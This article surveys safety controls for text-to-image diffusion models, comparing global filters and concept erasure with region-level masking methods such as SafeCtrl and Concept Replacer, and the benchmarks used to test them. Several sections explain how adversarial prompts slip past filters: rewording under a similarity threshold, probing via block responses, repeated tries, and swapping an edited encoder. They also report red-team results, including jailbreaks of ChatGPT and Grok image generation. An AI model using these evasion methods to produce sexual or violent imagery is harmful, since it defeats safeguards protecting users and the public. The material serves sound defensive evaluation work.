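# Region-level safety controls for image generators and how to test them against adversarial prompts

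## How an image generator works and where safety controls act

Text-to-image models generate pictures from written descriptions. They can usually produce sexual, violent or otherwise harmful images, so the people who release them add safety controls. Most of these controls are global, meaning that they refuse the whole prompt, alter the whole model or withhold the whole picture. A region-level control is designed to find and change only the unsafe part of the picture, leaving the rest as the generator would have drawn it. Its designers often claim that it is also harder to get around with an adversarial prompt, which is a prompt worded or optimised so that a safety control fails to detect what the generator will draw. Whether this is true depends a good deal on where in the generator the control acts and what information is available there.

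### From a prompt to a picture

Most open image generators are latent diffusion models, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). In training, developers add noise to real images and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it bit by bit. "Latent" means that this happens on a compressed version of the image. A pair of networks called an autoencoder compresses images and restores them. In Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of this kind, the autoencoder shrinks the image eightfold in each direction and keeps four numbers per position, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*. This reduces a picture of 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64 positions, which takes 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432.

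For example, Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* runs the prompt "A watercolor painting of an otter" through the model.

The text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that later guides image generation. Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images to give each caption and its image similar vectors. Each token's vector depends on its context, so in a prompt for a watercolor painting of an otter, the vector for "otter" also contains information about "watercolor" and "painting".

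Next the program fills the 64-by-64 grid with random noise generated from a number called the seed. With the seed and the other settings fixed, the same prompt gives the same picture each time, so a tester can run a prompt with and without a control and attribute any difference to the control.

Then come the denoising steps, 30 of them in the notebook. At each step a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the grid to take in the whole scene and then expands it again, predicts the noise in the current latent. It makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

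ε̃ = ε(z) + s · (ε(z, prompt) − ε(z))

Here z is the current latent, ε the predicted noise and s the guidance scale, which the notebook sets to 7.5. This technique is called classifier-free guidance, and several safety controls add another term to it. The program subtracts part of the combined prediction from z and moves to the next step. *SP-Guard* (2025), which presents a region-level control, cites earlier work reporting that the prompt has most of its influence in the early steps, while the later ones fill in detail from what is already in the latent. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

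The words reach the picture through cross-attention, a layer that recurs throughout the U-Net and runs at every denoising step. Rombach and colleagues give it as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Q holds one vector, called a query, for each patch of the forming image. For each token of the prompt, K holds a key vector and V holds a value vector, both computed from the text encoder's output. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a match score for every pair of patch and token. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax turns each patch's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplying these weights by V gives each patch a weighted mix of the token values. For example, "otter" might get much of the weight in a patch that is turning into fur, while "watercolor" might get more in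 a patch of background.

Reading one token's weights across all patches also gives a rough map of where in the picture that token has its effect. This map is a natural starting point for a mask, which sets how strongly a control acts at each place.

### The move to diffusion transformers

Newer generators have dropped the U-Net. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion 3, which cuts the latent into patches of 2 by 2 positions and puts them in one sequence with the text tokens. A transformer then processes the sequence without a separate cross-attention layer. In current models, any text or image token can attend to all the others (*Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, 2026), so information flows both ways between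 words and image.

The larger attention operation still contains an equivalent of cross-attention. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it in FLUX, a widely used open diffusion transformer. For a 512-by-512 picture, FLUX handles 512 text tokens and 1,024 image tokens, so its attention matrix has 1,536 rows and 1,536 columns. One of the matrix's four blocks links image tokens to text tokens, as cross-attention did, so a region detector could read its map from that block. But the softmax now spreads each patch's weight over both the words and the other patches, so the weights on the words no longer add up to one, and a threshold tuned on a U-Net may not work here.

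Older safety methods have not transferred well to Flux. Many of them edit a model's cross-attention layers so that it no longer draws a chosen concept, a technique called concept erasure. According to *EraseAnything++* (2026), these methods only partly remove the concept there. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) avoids this problem by changing only the CLIP text encoder, which Flux still uses alongside a second text encoder.

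Safety research has been slow to move to newer image generators. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports that earlier erasure studies used Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 2022 model, more than any other. Two papers from October 2026 still rely on it, though both add some tests on newer models. They are *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), which gives computational efficiency as the reason, and Park, Lee and Shim's *Keep It CALM* (2026). In *InGuard* (2026), Alibaba's AAIG team lists Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage, FLUX and Z-Image as the modern open models. A robustness figure from Stable Diffusion v1.4 is only a hint of how a defense will perform on one of these, so the test needs to be run again on that model.

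### Five places for a control

Park and colleagues group safety interventions by the stage of generation at which they act. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts erasure methods by the component they modify. Together with checks on the finished picture, these groupings give five places where safety controls can act.

| Place | What the control has to go on | Usual reach |
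|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's words | Global |
| Text encoder | The vectors for those words | Global across the picture, though it can single out words |
| Weights | Nothing about the request, since developers make the change beforehand | Global |
| Denoising steps | The half-formed image and the words together | Global or region-level |
| Finished image | The pixels | Usually global, can be region-level |

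The simplest prompt filter compares the vector of the incoming text with the vectors of known unsafe prompts and discards the request if any pair is too similar. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe this as the common scheme in *Disciplined Diffusion*. Other systems have a language model rewrite the prompt. Controls at this stage cannot act on a region of the image because no image exists yet.

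Controls at the text encoder are easy to mistake for region-level ones. *SafeGuider* (2025) scores the whole prompt from the vector of the token that marks the end of the text, lets anything above 0.5 through unchanged and steers the rest toward a safe picture. CALM, the control that Park and colleagues propose, is finer. It moves only those token vectors that fall on the unsafe side of a boundary, by the smallest amount that brings them back. Even so, every patch of the picture then draws on the same edited vectors, and being selective about words does not make a control selective about places. (CALM also applies a second correction during denoising, at each position of the latent, so a single control can occupy two of the five places.)

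Developers can change the weights in two main ways. They can retrain the network until its noise prediction for an unwanted concept matches its prediction for a harmless substitute, such as "Artist" for "Van Gogh" in one of Kim and Qi's examples. Or they can calculate the edit directly, usually for the matrices that produce K and V. Both methods apply to every prompt and every patch. Their practical advantage is that someone who downloads the model has no separate safety component to switch off.

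Region-level control fits naturally into the denoising steps, where the model relates words in the prompt to places in the image. However, the distinction between regional and global control is not always clear. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that adds a third noise prediction, based on a written list of unwanted concepts, and steers away from it. The steering is calculated separately for each element of the latent and is zero wherever the prompt is not pushing the latent toward those concepts, so it can act locally. *SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless classifies the method as global model editing. This is reasonable because the method has no separate step for finding an unsafe area, and at its strongest setting it often changes about as much of the picture as simply telling the model what to avoid.

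SafeCtrl itself is a clearer case. It runs alongside a frozen U-Net and computes two attention outputs, the ordinary one, Z, and a safer one, Z′. A mask M then blends them at each position:

Z_new = Z · (1 − M) + Z′ · M

Where M is zero, the layer's ordinary output is unchanged. Later layers mix information between patches, so the rest of the picture may still change slightly. *SP-Guard* also uses a mask, but applies it to the guidance term. Other controls at this stage are global, such as the detector in *InGuard*, which estimates the finished latent partway through generation and stops the whole request if the estimate looks unsafe.

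The last place a safety control can act is on the finished image. Stable Diffusion ships with a safety checker, a CLIP-based classifier that withholds pictures it flags as sexual. A separate check like this is easy to leave out. In 2022 Schramowski and colleagues tried the image site lexica.art with examples they knew the checker would withhold, and the site generated them, apparently without restriction. A check can also apply to part of an image. notai.tech's *NudeNet*, an open-source nudity detector, returns a box around each body part it finds, and the package can also produce a censored copy of the picture. Disciplined Diffusion looks for the area most closely tied to a harmful concept and edits that area, so the user still gets a picture back.

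### Attackers and the usual measures

In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang and colleagues define the attacker's task as an optimisation problem in which the attacker alters a prompt by a limited amount, keeping it as close as possible to the harmful aim while getting it past the filter. This definition is useful but narrow, because people also write such prompts by hand, with no limit on how far they stray from an original. In their work on diffusion transformers, Zhang and colleagues count hand-written prompts as part of the threat. A test suite that left them out would make the control look more effective than it is.

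An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the attacker sends prompts and sees outputs, as a customer of an online service does. With white-box access, the attacker also has the model's weights and gradients. The gradients show how a small change in the input would change the output, which allows a much more directed search. Kim and Qi instead distinguish attacks that use the diffusion model's internals from attacks that do not. Their second group is not the same as black-box, because some attacks in it run their search on a public copy of CLIP. If the target uses the same encoder, the attacker knows that component exactly without having seen the rest of the model.

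The standard measure in such a test is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that produce an image that a judge classifies as unsafe. The judge is a classifier or person that evaluates the images after the test and is not part of the safety control. Names for this measure vary between papers. Kim and Qi define "erasure success rate" as the share of images in which a classifier still detects the erased concept, so lower is better despite the name. On adversarial prompts, this rate is effectively an ASR.

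Five other measures appear in nearly every study. I2P ("inappropriate image prompts") is a set of 4,703 real user prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected from lexica.art, in seven categories such as violence, self-harm and sexual content. Studies often use NudeNet, which can also serve as a control, to judge whether a picture contains nudity. It sorts detections under 18 labels, including covered and exposed body parts, and gives each one a confidence score. CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt by comparing their CLIP vectors, and higher is better. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of a set of generated pictures with those of a reference set, and lower means closer. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two pictures using the features of a neural network. A low LPIPS between the protected and unprotected versions of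 a harmless picture means the control barely changed it.

Researchers often report I2P results next to attack results, but I2P prompts come from ordinary users and are not adversarial. An automatic toxicity scorer rated only 1.5% of them toxic as text, yet Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced inappropriate images from them 39% of the time, as judged by NudeNet together with a broader classifier called Q16. A low rate on I2P is therefore evidence about how a control performs in everyday use, but little evidence about how it performs against someone trying to get past it.

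In Schramowski and colleagues' own tests, the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion cut the 39% to 9%, and they suspect that most of the remainder were false alarms from the judge. FID rose from 14.43 to 18.76, a loss of quality by that measure. But when they showed people pictures made with and without the control, about 64% of the judgements rated the controlled picture as good or better.

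## Why controls on the whole prompt or image are bypassed

A global control has to handle every prompt users might send, so an attacker needs only one that gets through. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which carries a BBC report, and Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describe how the security firm Mindgard got such images from both commercial chatbots. OpenAI then said it had added safeguards. Grok's terms of service already warn that output may be sexual or violent.

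Four weaknesses make bypasses like these possible. They are clearest in filters that simply allow or block a request. Global controls that change the model itself avoid some of these weaknesses, and the best such controls stop almost all the adversarial prompts in the published test sets. The common claim that global controls are easy to bypass is therefore true of only some of them.

### A threshold on similarity

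The similarity-based prompt filter that Zhang and colleagues describe in *Disciplined Diffusion* applies a single rule:

discard p if S(E(p), E(c)) ≥ τ for any c in C; otherwise allow p

Here p is the prompt, C the list of unsafe concepts, E the text encoder and τ the threshold. S is usually cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

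Suppose the threshold is 0.80. The scores below are invented, and the last column shows how closely the image would match what the attacker wants.

| Prompt | Highest similarity to a listed concept | Filter's decision | Match to the attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for an unsafe picture | 0.91 | Discard | 1.00 |
| Rewording of that request | 0.78 | Allow | 0.94 |
| Illustration for a breast-screening leaflet | 0.82 | Discard | 0.20 |
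| Mountain lake at dawn | 0.15 | Allow | 0.02 |

The rewording lowers the filter's score by 0.13, which is enough to pass, but it lowers the picture's match to the attacker's aim by only 0.06. The two scores can change by different amounts because the filter's score depends on the distance to a few listed points, while the picture depends on everything the generator learned about the words. A scene can usually be described in many ways that are some distance from the list, and according to Zhang and colleagues, search-based attacks look for such a description.

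A longer list of concepts helps, but each new concept only covers prompts similar to it. Zhang and colleagues instead compare a prompt with whole sets of harmful and harmless examples. They reason that an adversarial prompt may score low against every listed concept and still look unlike ordinary harmless prompts.

### The filter and the generator use different information

A filter separate from the generator often uses a different representation of the prompt than the generator does. It may check the words against a blocklist, pass them to a separate classifier, or reduce the whole prompt to one vector, although the generator uses a vector for every token. Because the unsafe meaning can be in only a few tokens, *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains its control on individual token vectors.

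A prompt that looks harmless or nonsensical can pass a word-based filter and still produce an unsafe image. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung) gives direct evidence of this in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, where the vectors of adversarial prompts had a positive similarity to the vector for "nudity".

They also ran four published sets of adversarial prompts past several text filters. On average 40.2% of the prompts got past Microsoft's filter and 30.3% got past OpenAI's. GuardT2I, which uses a language model to interpret the text encoder's vectors, missed only 5.9%. That fits the explanation, but it can't be the whole story, because Latent Guard also builds on the text encoder and missed 27.9%. (These figures count the prompts that each filter missed. Some of those prompts may have produced harmless pictures,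 so the rates are not quite comparable with an ASR based on images.)

Checking the finished image avoids the mismatch over words because the checker works from pixels. But the checker has learned its own distinction between safe and unsafe pictures, and an attacker can search for unsafe pictures that it classifies as safe. Rando and colleagues published a red-teaming study of Stable Diffusion's safety filter as early as 2022.

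### What a block reveals

Each time a filter blocks or allows a prompt, the user learns which side of the filter's boundary the prompt is on. Each result gives at most one bit of information, but in the ideal case ten results are enough to tell 1,024 possibilities apart. An attacker can use these results to guide an automated search without knowing how the filter works.

One remedy is to return a harmless picture instead of a refusal. Region-level controls can do this by editing out the unsafe part, which Zhang and colleagues give as one reason for their design. Other controls can also avoid refusals. *SafeGuider*, a global control, produces a safe picture for a prompt it judges unsafe, and a model with an edited text encoder gives no separate refusal.

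Hiding the block by returning a harmless substitute image doesn't stop an attacker from probing either. The attacker can still look at the image or run a classifier on it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that traces of unsafe content in the output can guide an attacker toward a bypass. The substitute probably makes the search slower and more expensive, but a tester would have to measure how much slower.

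### False alarms and repeated tries

In the invented example, lowering the threshold to 0.75 would catch the rewording, but it would also catch more harmless prompts. The filter already discarded the screening leaflet at 0.80.

Even a small false-alarm rate is a serious problem when most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are unsafe. A filter that catches all 1,000 but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will turn away 9,990 harmless requests, so about 10 in every 11 blocks are mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which real filters wrongly blocked up to 99% of images with no sexual content. To keep its users, an operator would have to loosen such a filter, which would let more unsafe requests through.

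Repeated tries then turn an occasional miss into a likely one. If each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a 2% chance per try, 100 tries give 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The chance passes one half at the 35th try.

The 87% figure depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Repeating a prompt with the same seed and settings does not improve the chance of success. Even with fresh seeds, an ASR of 2% might mean that a few prompts nearly always work and the rest never do, in which case retrying a failed prompt would not help. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Limits on the number of requests, or bans after several blocks, reduce n, the number of attempts. The 87% is best treated as a reason to ask how many attempts a test allowed,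 and the same arithmetic applies to a region-level control.

### Erasing the word but not the picture

Concept erasure has no threshold to probe, but it may cut only the link between the words and the concept, so the image network can still draw it.

According to Kim and Qi, erasure in the text encoder aims to give the unwanted phrase nearly the same vector as a harmless one. DES (Ahn and Jung's proposed control), AdvUnlearn and TEA all work this way and leave the image network unchanged. Ordinary unsafe prompts no longer produce the vectors that lead to nudity, but the network still responds to those vectors. A different wording might still produce them, or the unsafe content might come in through another input.

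Ahn and Jung's tests on image editing offer some evidence for this. They gave an inpainting model, which redraws part of an existing picture, adversarial prompts and input pictures, some of which NudeNet already flagged for nudity. When a white-box attack changed only the text, NudeNet flagged 18.0% of DES's outputs, the same share as of the inputs. When the attack changed both text and image, NudeNet flagged 26.2% of the outputs and 13.1% of the inputs. Without any control, the figure was 60.7%. All these percentages are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test used 61 pictures and that the attack on both text and image produced 16 flagged outputs from a set with 8 flagged inputs. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect if the image network could still draw the concept.

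People who have the model's weights have more ways to bypass a control. Farashah and colleagues leave open how well TEA resists relearning attacks, in which further training brings an erased concept back. Someone running the model on their own machine could also replace the edited text encoder with the original, if the original is public. An ordinary customer of an online service can do neither, so the same control can be much stronger there than in a downloadable model.

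### How the strongest global controls perform

The most useful comparison is in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). They tested existing controls and their own, SAGE, on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with the same generation settings. Four of their five prompt sets contain adversarial prompts from the published attacks MMA-Diffusion, SneakyPrompt, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. The fifth is the sexual part of I2P. They used NudeNet to judge the images.

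The table gives the ASR averaged over the five sets. It also gives two utility measures, CLIP score and TIFA, for which higher is better. TIFA tests whether the picture contains what the prompt describes.

| Control | What it changes | Average ASR (%) | CLIP score | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | Nothing | 67.6 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium setting | Guidance during denoising | 59.8 | 25.5 | 73.9 |
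| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 38.1 | 22.3 | 60.1 |
| RECE | U-Net weights | 18.1 | 26.0 | 74.8 |
| MACE | U-Net weights | 7.4 | 23.8 | 62.6 |
| STEREO | U-Net weights | 2.5 | 24.6 | 69.9 |
| SAGE | Text encoder | 1.2 | 26.4 | 75.4 |
| DES | Text encoder | 1.0 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 0.4 | 23.9 | 63.1 |

On these numbers, DES and AdvUnlearn are not easy to bypass, even without I2P, whose prompts aren't adversarial. Over the four adversarial sets alone, the average is 75.9% for the base model, about 1.0% for DES and 0.3% for AdvUnlearn.

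Results varied widely between defenses, so the choice of baseline matters. Safe Latent Diffusion, at the medium setting used here, stopped very little, and Safe-CLIP still let through more than a third. If a region-level control beats only these two, that is little evidence that acting on regions made it robust. It needs to be compared with DES or AdvUnlearn.

DES gets its result by moving unsafe prompts a long way from where they started. For each unsafe prompt, it finds the safe prompt in its training set whose vector is least similar, and then subtracts some of the direction associated with nudity:

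t = s* − λ · n/‖n‖

Here s* is the vector of the chosen safe prompt, n is the vector for "nudity", λ is the amount to subtract and t is the resulting target. Training moves the unsafe prompt's vector toward t, keeps the vectors of safe prompts close to their originals, and gives the word "nudity" roughly the vector of an empty prompt. Ahn and Jung used 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, and training took 90 seconds on Stable Diffusion v1.5.

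Training on ordinary unsafe prompts also stops adversarial ones. Ahn and Jung attribute this to both kinds sharing the same part of the encoder's space, so that moving one moves the other. After training, the adversarial prompts they examined had a negative similarity to the original "nudity" vector. The second weakness above also matters less here because the control changes the same vectors that the generator uses, so there is no separate filter whose results could conflict with the generator's.

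AdvUnlearn addresses adversarial prompts more directly by training the text encoder to steer them toward neutral pictures. This takes more computation and, as the table shows, reduces utility more.

SafeGuider also reports strong results, with a maximum ASR of 5.48% across its attack scenarios. Because this is a maximum and not an average, it isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

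### The hidden loss of utility

DES appears to degrade the model's output very little by the usual measures. Its CLIP score is 25.5, against 26.5 for the base model, and its FID is slightly better, at 16.23 against 17.23. AdvUnlearn's CLIP score drops further, to 23.9, but we can't tell from that score what users would notice.

Yousaf and colleagues argue that FID and CLIP score are too coarse. FID ignores the prompt, and CLIP score is poor at detecting the wrong number of objects or an object of the wrong colour. TIFA checks such details by having a vision-language model answer questions about each picture, such as whether an object is present or how many there are. The version used here has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions.

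On TIFA, DES scored 6.2% below the base model and AdvUnlearn 17.3% below it. The losses varied by question type. DES fell from 84.1 to 71.1 on questions about food but by only about one point on spatial relations, while AdvUnlearn fell from 63.6 to 44.5 on counting. The losses were larger on long prompts. On 100 prompts averaging 66 words, with GPT-4o as the judge, the base model scored 56.1, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0.

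The suggested cause is that safety training squeezes the vectors of harmless prompts together, so that the generator has less to distinguish them by. Yousaf and colleagues measure this as

R = S_edited / S_original

where S is the average squared distance of the prompts' vectors from their mean. R was 0.80 for DES and about 0.72 for AdvUnlearn. For DES, the categories that shrank most also tended to lose most on TIFA (a correlation of −0.86 between R and the loss). A correlation like that could have other causes, but there is also an experiment. When the researchers added a term to DES's training that penalises shrinkage, its TIFA score rose from 71.6 to 74.5, while the average ASR barely moved, from 1.0% to 1.1%.

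The second of SAGE's two terms keeps similar prompts similar. SAGE reaches 75.4 on TIFA with an ASR of 1.2%. So at least on this model, a global control can be hard to bypass without losing much accuracy, and the older trade-off between resistance to bypass and accuracy came partly from how designers trained their controls.

### Direct attacks and newer models

Most of the low rates in the table come from fixed prompt sets, which attackers made earlier against other systems. These rates show that a control stops known prompts, but not what happens when someone searches for prompts that work against that particular control.

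Theory suggests the same caution. Farashah and colleagues prove a bound for controls that change only the text encoder:

risk on unsafe prompts ≤ risk on harmless prompts + d/2

"Risk" is the chance that the picture shows the erased concept, and d measures how well a classifier can use the prompts' vectors to tell the two groups apart. If training makes the groups hard to separate, d is small and so is the risk. However, the risk is an average over a given distribution of prompts, so the bound gives no guarantee for unusual prompts that an attacker chooses from outside that distribution.

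Ahn and Jung's white-box tests support this. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, an optimisation attack on models with erased concepts, the attack success rate was 18.3% for DES and 19.7% for AdvUnlearn, compared with 95.8% for the unprotected model. Both defences averaged below 2% against the fixed sets in the same study. DES averaged 6.5% over four white-box attacks.

Yousaf and colleagues report a more favourable result from another white-box attack, which they describe as adaptive. Its success rate was 1.3% to 2.3% against SAGE and 2.6% to 6.8% against AdvUnlearn, depending on which of three judges they used. I would not rely too heavily on this result alone, because the attack aims for wording whose text vector matches that of an unsafe phrase. If the edited encoder already gives that phrase a safe vector, even a perfect match produces a safe picture.

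DES and SAGE are less effective on newer generators. Ahn and Jung's abstract gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 9.47% for DES on FLUX.1, although the four attacks in their main results average 8.86%. Both figures are far below the unprotected model's 56.4%, but many times the 0.52% that DES reached on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Ahn and Jung suggest that FLUX.1's use of more than one text encoder adds to the difficulty. SAGE also does worse on Stable Diffusion v2.1, with an average ASR of 12.2%, even though that model is older than FLUX.1.

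The gap is wider still on Stable Diffusion 3.5-large, where Farashah and colleagues measured 42.8% for the base model, 24.9% for DES and 7.5% for TEA. On v1.4, they found almost no difference between the two controls, with 1.18% for DES and 1.14% for TEA. TEA is their own method, and they may have tuned it more carefully than DES, so the size of its lead is uncertain. The drop in DES's performance is better supported, because Ahn and Jung also saw one when they moved it to FLUX.1.

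Nearly all of this evidence concerns nudity. Ahn and Jung used I2P to test violence, hate, self-harm and similar categories, as did Yousaf and colleagues. DES let through about 2% on I2P. I2P's prompts come from ordinary users, so these controls remain largely untested against adversarial prompts for violent images.

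## Finding an unsafe region and suppressing it during generation

A region-level control has to find the patches where unsafe content is forming and give the generator something else to draw there. SafeCtrl, which Zhang and colleagues built on Stable Diffusion v2.1, is a good example because it has a separate part for each task.

The main difficulty is that clear outlines appear late in denoising, when much of the picture is already settled. Much of the difference between designs is in how they handle this.

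### How SafeCtrl builds its mask

SafeCtrl's detector is an attention operation whose keys come from a few learned "unsafe" tokens instead of the user's prompt. These tokens are vectors that don't correspond to any particular word. Training adjusts them to match the image features of unsafe concepts, so one token might come to represent nudity and another violence.

At each denoising step, the detector does the following:

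1. A small trained layer turns the U-Net's features for each patch into a query.
2. Another trained layer turns the unsafe tokens into keys.
3. Comparing queries with keys gives a cross-attention map, A_cross, with high values where a patch resembles an unsafe concept.
4. A self-attention map, A_self, records how strongly each patch relates to every other patch.
5. Multiplying the two gives the mask: M = vec(A_cross) · A_self, where "vec" means laying the grid out as a single row.

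The multiplication spreads scores among related patches. Suppose two patches belong to the same arm and have cross-attention scores of 0.9 and 0.3, while a patch of wall has 0.1. If each arm patch divides its self-attention evenly between the two, and the wall patch attends only to itself, the mask values are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The arm patch that the detector nearly missed now scores as high as its neighbour, and the wall patch's score stays low.

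This calculation does not use the user's prompt directly, so rewording the prompt can change the mask only by changing the image features.

Masks can flicker from one step to the next, so SafeCtrl averages each new mask with the previous result:

smoothed mask = 0.3 · previous smoothed mask + 0.7 · new mask

The weight on the past, α, is 0.3, so earlier detections fade quickly. If a patch has a value of 0.9 and the detector misses it completely for one step, its value drops to 0.27, and a second miss brings it to 0.08. Smoothing therefore reduces the effect of a brief error but can't keep a patch's value high through a long one.

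### Blending in a safer signal

SafeCtrl uses the smoothed mask, M, to blend the ordinary output, Z, with a safer output, Z′: Z_new = Z · (1 − M) + Z′ · M. It computes Z′ from the same image queries and prompt vectors as Z, but with separate key and value matrices trained to favor safe pictures. The prompt therefore still guides the unsafe patches.

If one entry of a patch has Z = 0.8 and Z′ = 0.1, a mask of 0.9 gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17, which is close to the safe value. A mask of 0.4 gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.52, so most of the original signal survives. Because there is no threshold above which the control acts at full strength, a detector that finds the right place with only moderate confidence will only partly suppress the content there.

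SafeCtrl does not specify what should replace the unsafe content, so the result depends on what the generator is likely to produce in that spot. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, a ghost becomes a snowman, a monster becomes something like a cat, and a gun becomes a toy.

### Training the two parts

The detector learns from ten images per concept, each with a mask, M′, that marks the target area. Its training loss has two terms:

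L = λ₁ · CE(A_cross, M′) + λ₂ · ‖M − M′‖²

CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong classifications. It pulls the unsafe tokens' matches toward the marked area, while the squared error corrects the shape of the final mask. The two λs set the balance between these terms. Training updates only the tokens and the small layers that produce queries and keys.

The suppression part learns from pairs of whole images, one safe and one unsafe, so nobody has to mark where the unsafe content is. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers first developed to train language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Training adjusts the matrices behind Z′ so that, compared with a frozen reference copy, the model with SafeCtrl predicts the noise in the safe image better and the noise in the unsafe image worse.

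This saves a lot of labelling, since only the detector needs masks. But it also means that the suppression part learns on whole pictures and meets the mask for the first time when the control is in use. Nothing in its training teaches it to produce a safe patch that fits beside an unchanged one. The results suggest that this matters less than one might expect. On I2P, NudeNet detections fell from 586 for the base model to 55, and the CLIP score barely moved, from 31.65 to 31.54. (Applying the suppression everywhere, without the mask, removed slightly more nudity but changed the pictures much more.)

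In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues released a version of SafeCtrl that keeps the same two-part design and the same kind of preference training. They now also claim better resistance to adversarial prompts.

### How accurate the mask is, and when

No large public set of unsafe images has pixel-level labels, so Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on parts of cars, faces and horses instead. They measured mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area that the predicted and true masks share by the area that either covers, then averages the result over categories. If a detector marks 100 patches, the true region also has 100, and they share 80, the score is 80/120, or 67%. A score in the sixties or seventies can therefore mean that the mask covers most of the target.

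The table compares SafeCtrl with SLiMe, a segmentation method that also learns from a few labelled images, and with *Concept Replacer* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2024), an earlier control from the SafeCtrl group. All three used ten training images.

| Method | Car parts (mIoU, %) | Face parts (mIoU, %) | Horse parts (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiMe | 68.3 | 75.7 | 63.3 |
| Concept Replacer | 69.3 | 78.1 | 64.3 |
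| SafeCtrl | 72.1 | 78.3 | 65.7 |

SafeCtrl's lead is small, but it gets there without the second copy of the U-Net that Concept Replacer needs.

These averages hide weaker results on small targets. Concept Replacer scores 82.3% on car bodies but only 52.6% on licence plates, and 90.0% on faces but 63.7% on eyebrows. Scores for unsafe content that takes up a small part of a picture may well be closer to those for licence plates. Car parts also have fairly definite edges, whereas it's much less clear where a violent or frightening region ends.

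Accuracy also depends on how far generation has progressed. Stable Diffusion's noise levels run from 1,000, which is pure noise, down to 1. In SafeCtrl's tests, mIoU stayed low through the noisy stages, then rose sharply and plateaued at roughly the last 200 levels, which correspond to the last ten steps in a run of 50 evenly spaced steps. Zhang and colleagues use this result to justify applying suppression mainly in the later stages.

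Waiting limits what can be changed, because the prompt has most of its influence in the early steps, and the composition and poses are presumably fixed by the last ten. Still, turning a ghost into a snowman is a large change to make so late, so either the late steps allow larger changes than this suggests, or the soft mask already has some effect earlier.

### Concept Replacer: segment early, then substitute

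Zhang and colleagues made the opposite choice about timing in Concept Replacer. Their detector is a copy of the U-Net, fine-tuned on one to ten labelled images, which takes a "location prompt" naming the concept to find. They noticed that its coarse attention maps separate concepts well but have blurred edges, while the fine maps have sharp detail but mix concepts together. So they combine them as

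A_cross = A_low + A_low · A_high

The method uses the fine map, A_high, only where the coarse map, A_low, already has a match. The gain on face parts was slight, from 77.5% to 77.8%. As in SafeCtrl, multiplying by a self-attention map gives the final mask.

In the second stage, the operator writes a replacement prompt, and the generator uses it inside the mask and the user's prompt elsewhere. The equation has the same form as SafeCtrl's blend, but Z′ is computed from the replacement prompt through the model's ordinary matrices, so this stage needs no training.

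An operator might prefer a fixed substitute because it gives direct control over what appears, but the substitute may not suit the scene. SafeCtrl criticises the same team's earlier method for this, giving the example of a person in a garden who ends up in pajamas.

To choose when to substitute, they replaced Brad Pitt with Leonardo DiCaprio at different noise levels. Switching above level 900 changed the picture greatly, while later switches preserved its overall structure. They chose level 666 as a compromise. The detector averages its maps at levels 766, 726 and 666, well before the point in generation where SafeCtrl's detector became accurate.

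Concept Replacer's benchmark scores are hard to apply to actual use because the segmentation tests averaged its maps at noise levels 5, 50 and 100, where the photographs are almost free of noise. Its 78.1% on face parts therefore does not measure its accuracy on a half-formed image at level 700. The detector also runs at only two or three steps. If it finds nothing, generation continues without the control, so unsafe content that becomes recognisable later would go through.

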